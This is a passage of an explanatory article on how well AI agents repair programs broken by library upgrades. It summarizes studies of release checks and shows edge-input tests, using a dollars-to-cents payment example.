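BBCFixer's evidence pointed to the right function in only 51 of the 100 cases. In 27 of the others, it had not recorded the call in both runs, and in 11 it had ranked another call higher. In the remaining 11, the change didn't affect any recorded return value, such as when NumPy 2 changed how ordinary arithmetic operators combine different number types. Stronger models might need this kind of help less often, but the researchers didn't test any.

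### Repairs that start from a compiler error

A signature change is easier to locate in a compiled language because the compiler reports the faulty line. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to repair Java projects. It gives a model the faulty file, the error message, the line it refers to and a list of relevant changes in the library's signatures. In one project, `newInstance()` now required an argument. OpenAI's o3-mini supplied the current directory, and the project compiled and passed its tests.

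With the fullest prompt, o3-mini completely repaired 28 of 103 projects. In the rest, it fixed 78% of the individual errors. Byam gave each faulty file to the model only once, while the agents in BBCBench could run tests and revise their work, so these results don't show that signature changes are harder to repair than the changes in BBCBench.

Some projects compiled after the repair but then failed their tests. In one, the model had replaced a specific logging class with a more general one, and a test failed because the program no longer called an expected method. Reyes and colleagues point out that such a failure can come from the repair itself or from changed behaviour elsewhere in the library. A compiler error therefore helps to find one break but may conceal another that appears only once the code compiles.

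Byam counts a repair as successful when the project builds and passes its existing tests. *DepRepair* (2026), which turns release notes into repair rules, also relies on the caller's own tests. Relying on these tests is risky when they cover little of the program. In *TimeMachine-bench*, Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 11 models on 100 Python projects that had stopped working after upgrades. Some of the repairs passed only because the tests didn't exercise the code that was still wrong.

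### How many wrong repairs pass a release check

A release check is the test that a repaired caller must pass before anyone uses it. Researchers need to know which repairs are wrong, including those that pass, to measure how many wrong repairs the check lets through. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment in *Accepted but Wrong* to make this measurement possible.

The researchers wrote 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes in CPython (the standard version of Python), Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database program SQLite. Seven were controls that the changes didn't affect. In the others, an upgrade changes the behaviour of a small program or stops it from working, but the program's purpose stays the same. For every task, the researchers also wrote a menu of code fragments for building a repair, so they could run every repair that the fragments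 allowed.

A repair counted as correct if it satisfied a hidden contract, a set of further inputs and checks that no model ever saw. On those inputs, the repaired program had to meet the original requirement, produce the same required results as the old program did before the upgrade, and leave the same files behind. In seven tasks, none of the available repairs was correct, so the right decision was to release nothing.

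The main results cover 52 of the affected tasks. The release check ran each repair on one or more typical inputs and tested every stated requirement on the output. It still released 41.0% of the wrong repairs. In 18 of the tasks, even the old, unrepaired program passed.

One of the changes shows how this can happen. Python's `sum` function now adds decimal fractions more accurately, so totals may no longer match those in an existing ledger:

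```python
sum([1, 2, 3])     # 6 in Python 3.9 and in Python 3.12
sum([0.1] * 10)    # 0.9999999999999999 in 3.9, but 1.0 in 3.12
```

A check that uses only whole numbers can't distinguish the two versions. The second line is an edge input, an input chosen to test the behaviour that changed. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues added one edge input per task, written from the release note, the share of wrong repairs released fell from 41.0% to 6.5%, while the share of correct repairs blocked stayed at 1.0%.

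The researchers had seen this effect in an earlier study of many of the same changes, so they also looked separately at 15 changes they had added since. For those 15, the share fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

### What happens to 100 wrong repairs

The next table restates the results as the number of wrong repairs that would go into use out of every 100. The last three rows come from a separate experiment in which models wrote the whole program instead of choosing fragments.

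| 100 wrong repairs of this kind | Released after typical inputs only | Released after adding the edge input |
|---|---|---|
| From the menus, all changes | 41 | 6 or 7 |
| From the menus, silent changes | 57 | 8 |
| From the menus, changes that cause an error | 30 | 5 |
| Written freely by gpt-oss-20b | 52 | 11 |
| Written freely by qwen3.6 | 65 | 11 |
| Written freely by GPT-5.6-luna | 71 | 48 |

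Testing with typical inputs is least effective for silent changes, where more than half of the wrong repairs passed. These are also the changes that agents most often overlook during a task.

All 100 repairs in the table are wrong, so the table doesn't show how often a model's repair is wrong. To measure that, Chen, Zhu and colleagues had four models choose repairs from the menus, with 456 attempts per model for each type of check. If a repair failed the check, the model could revise it once.

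| Model | Wrong repairs released, typical inputs | Wrong repairs released, edge input added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 8 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 49 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 7 |

Adding the edge input didn't reduce the number of correct repairs any model released. The fall in GPT-5.6-luna's mistakes was not statistically significant, because it made few to begin with.

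Of the programs GPT-5.6-luna wrote freely, only 23 were wrong but ran without an error on the typical input, against 43 for gpt-oss-20b and 65 for qwen3.6. However, about half of those 23 also passed the edge input. The 48 in the table is a rough figure because it is based on so few programs, from only nine of the changes. Still, a stronger model may leave mistakes that are rarer and harder to catch. GPT-5.6-luna is a low-cost model, and the study tested no flagship model as a repairer, so nobody knows how well one edge input catches the mistakes of the best current agents.

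The figure of 41 depends on which wrong repairs were on the menus. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues enlarged the menus from 405 fragments to 1,491, typical inputs released only 27.8% of the wrong repairs, because most of the added ones failed obviously. With the edge input, the share was 4.5%. The large reduction with the edge input is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

They also added wrong repairs chosen to be difficult, which gave the same output as the old program on typical inputs. Of 297 such repairs, 31 passed the edge input, which tests only one point in the range of affected inputs. Of those 31, 18 were wrong for only part of that range, which didn't include the edge input, and another six used a slightly wrong limit.

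### Who should write the edge inputs

The same researchers wrote the edge inputs and the hidden contracts, so the inputs may have suited the contracts unusually well. To check this, they had GPT-5.6-luna write up to three inputs per task. They gave it the release note, the requirement and one typical input, but not the program or the hidden inputs. Its inputs reduced the share of wrong repairs released to 7.0%, nearly as low as with the researchers' own inputs.

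The researchers' edge input and the inputs from GPT-5.6-luna also complemented each other, and only 10 of the 297 difficult wrong repairs passed both.

Two smaller models wrote less useful inputs for the check. On the menus with the difficult repairs, the check accepted 18.2% of the wrong repairs when it used inputs from Qwen3-8B. Inputs from qwen3.6 reduced this to 9.4%, but the check then blocked 8.3% of the correct repairs. Some of qwen3.6's inputs, for example, depended on a module that the upgrade had removed, so no repair could reproduce the old result.

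Letting the model that makes the repair write its own tests would be simpler. In the experiment with menus, this reduced the wrong repairs released by Qwen3-8B from 98 to 80 and those released by gpt-oss-20b from 71 to 47, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Qwen3-8B wrote a valid test for only 30 of the 73 tasks.

There is only weak evidence that a model's tests repeat its own misreading of the release note. In the 21 tasks for which every model had written tests, models' own tests let through 16.1% of their wrong repairs on average, and tests from other models let through 18.7%. The capability of the model writing the tests seems to matter more than whether it also wrote the repair, though this comparison involves few repairs.

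For the freely written programs, the models also had to state the correct output for each of their tests, and they were often wrong. Their own tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs, 49% of qwen3.6's and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. In all the other checks, the expected output came from running the old program on the old version.

Some of the old results used by that method may no longer be required after a change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues planned to deal with this by having GPT-5.6-luna mark whether the old output for each of its inputs was still binding. A guard then discarded the inputs whose old outputs the model had marked as no longer binding. With the guard, the check let through 15.7% of the wrong repairs instead of 7.0%, and the guard didn't prevent any correct repairs from being blocked.

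The guard failed because GPT-5.6-luna had mislabelled many of the inputs that revealed the change. Change B puts `amount` in cents, but the invoice is still for 250 dollars and the supplier should still receive that sum. A model given a description of change B might easily label the old result for an amount of 250 as no longer applicable. The person responsible for the program should decide which results must stay the same.

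There is also some doubt about the hidden contracts. GPT-5.6-luna audited all 73 and flagged 34, most often because a check seemed stricter than the requirement. Three people, including the study's first author, then reviewed 40 contracts for strictness. They upheld none of the 11 strictness objections in their sample, although two of the reviewers found one other contract too strict. Only language models reviewed other questions, such as whether a contract was complete. Removing the most disputed checks didn't change any verdict, so these doubts probably have little effect on the main result. But the tasks included no web APIs or hosted tools, so applying that result to a tool like `transfer` is an inference.

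### An edge input for change B

Suppose an old program pays invoices with `transfer(account, total)`, where `total` is in dollars. The provider announces that the tool now expects a whole number of cents, and an agent repairs the program. A typical test would pay an invoice for 250 dollars and check for the reply "success". The old program and every repair in the next table would pass that test.

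The release check should therefore look at the money that arrives. Since the notice mentions cents, the edge input should be an amount that includes some, such as 19.99 dollars:

```python
# invoice total in dollars: cents the supplier received before the change
expected = {250: 25000, 19.99: 1999}

for total, cents in expected.items():
    bank = TestBank(version="new")
    pay_invoice(bank, "ACME", total)
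    assert bank.received_cents("ACME") == cents
```

Here is what the check finds for the old program and three possible repairs:

| Second argument of `transfer` | Invoice for 250 dollars | Invoice for 19.99 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| `total` (no repair) | Fails: pays 2.50 | Fails: the server rejects 19.99 |
| `int(total) * 100` | Passes | Fails: pays 19.00 |
| `int(total * 100)` | Passes | Fails: pays 19.98 |
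| `round(total * 100)` | Passes | Passes |

The two wrong repairs look reasonable and are right for every invoice in whole dollars. The first loses the 99 cents because `int` drops everything after the decimal point. The other loses one cent because the computer can't store 19.99 exactly, so multiplying it by 100 gives 1998.9999999999998, which `int` cuts to 1998. An operator who tested only the 250-dollar invoice would release either one.

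A wrong repair can still pass both inputs. An agent might decide that any total of 1,000 or more must already be in cents:

```python
amount = round(total * 100) if total < 1000 else round(total)
```

This version pays 50 dollars for an invoice of 5,000. A third input with a large total would catch this error, so it is worth asking a capable model for two or three more inputs, as in the study, and taking the expected amounts from payments recorded before the change.

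The same check catches an incomplete repair after change C. If the program never calls `confirm`, the supplier receives nothing and the first comparison fails.

`TestBank` should be the provider's own test account, if one exists. If the agent builds the simulated bank itself, it may put the same misunderstanding into both the bank and the repair, and the faulty repair would then pass the test.

An agent that calls `transfer` directly has no program to repair. Its operator instead corrects the tool description or the stored notes, or wraps the tool in a function such as `transfer_dollars`. The operator can test that correction on the same invoices, but needs to run each one several times.
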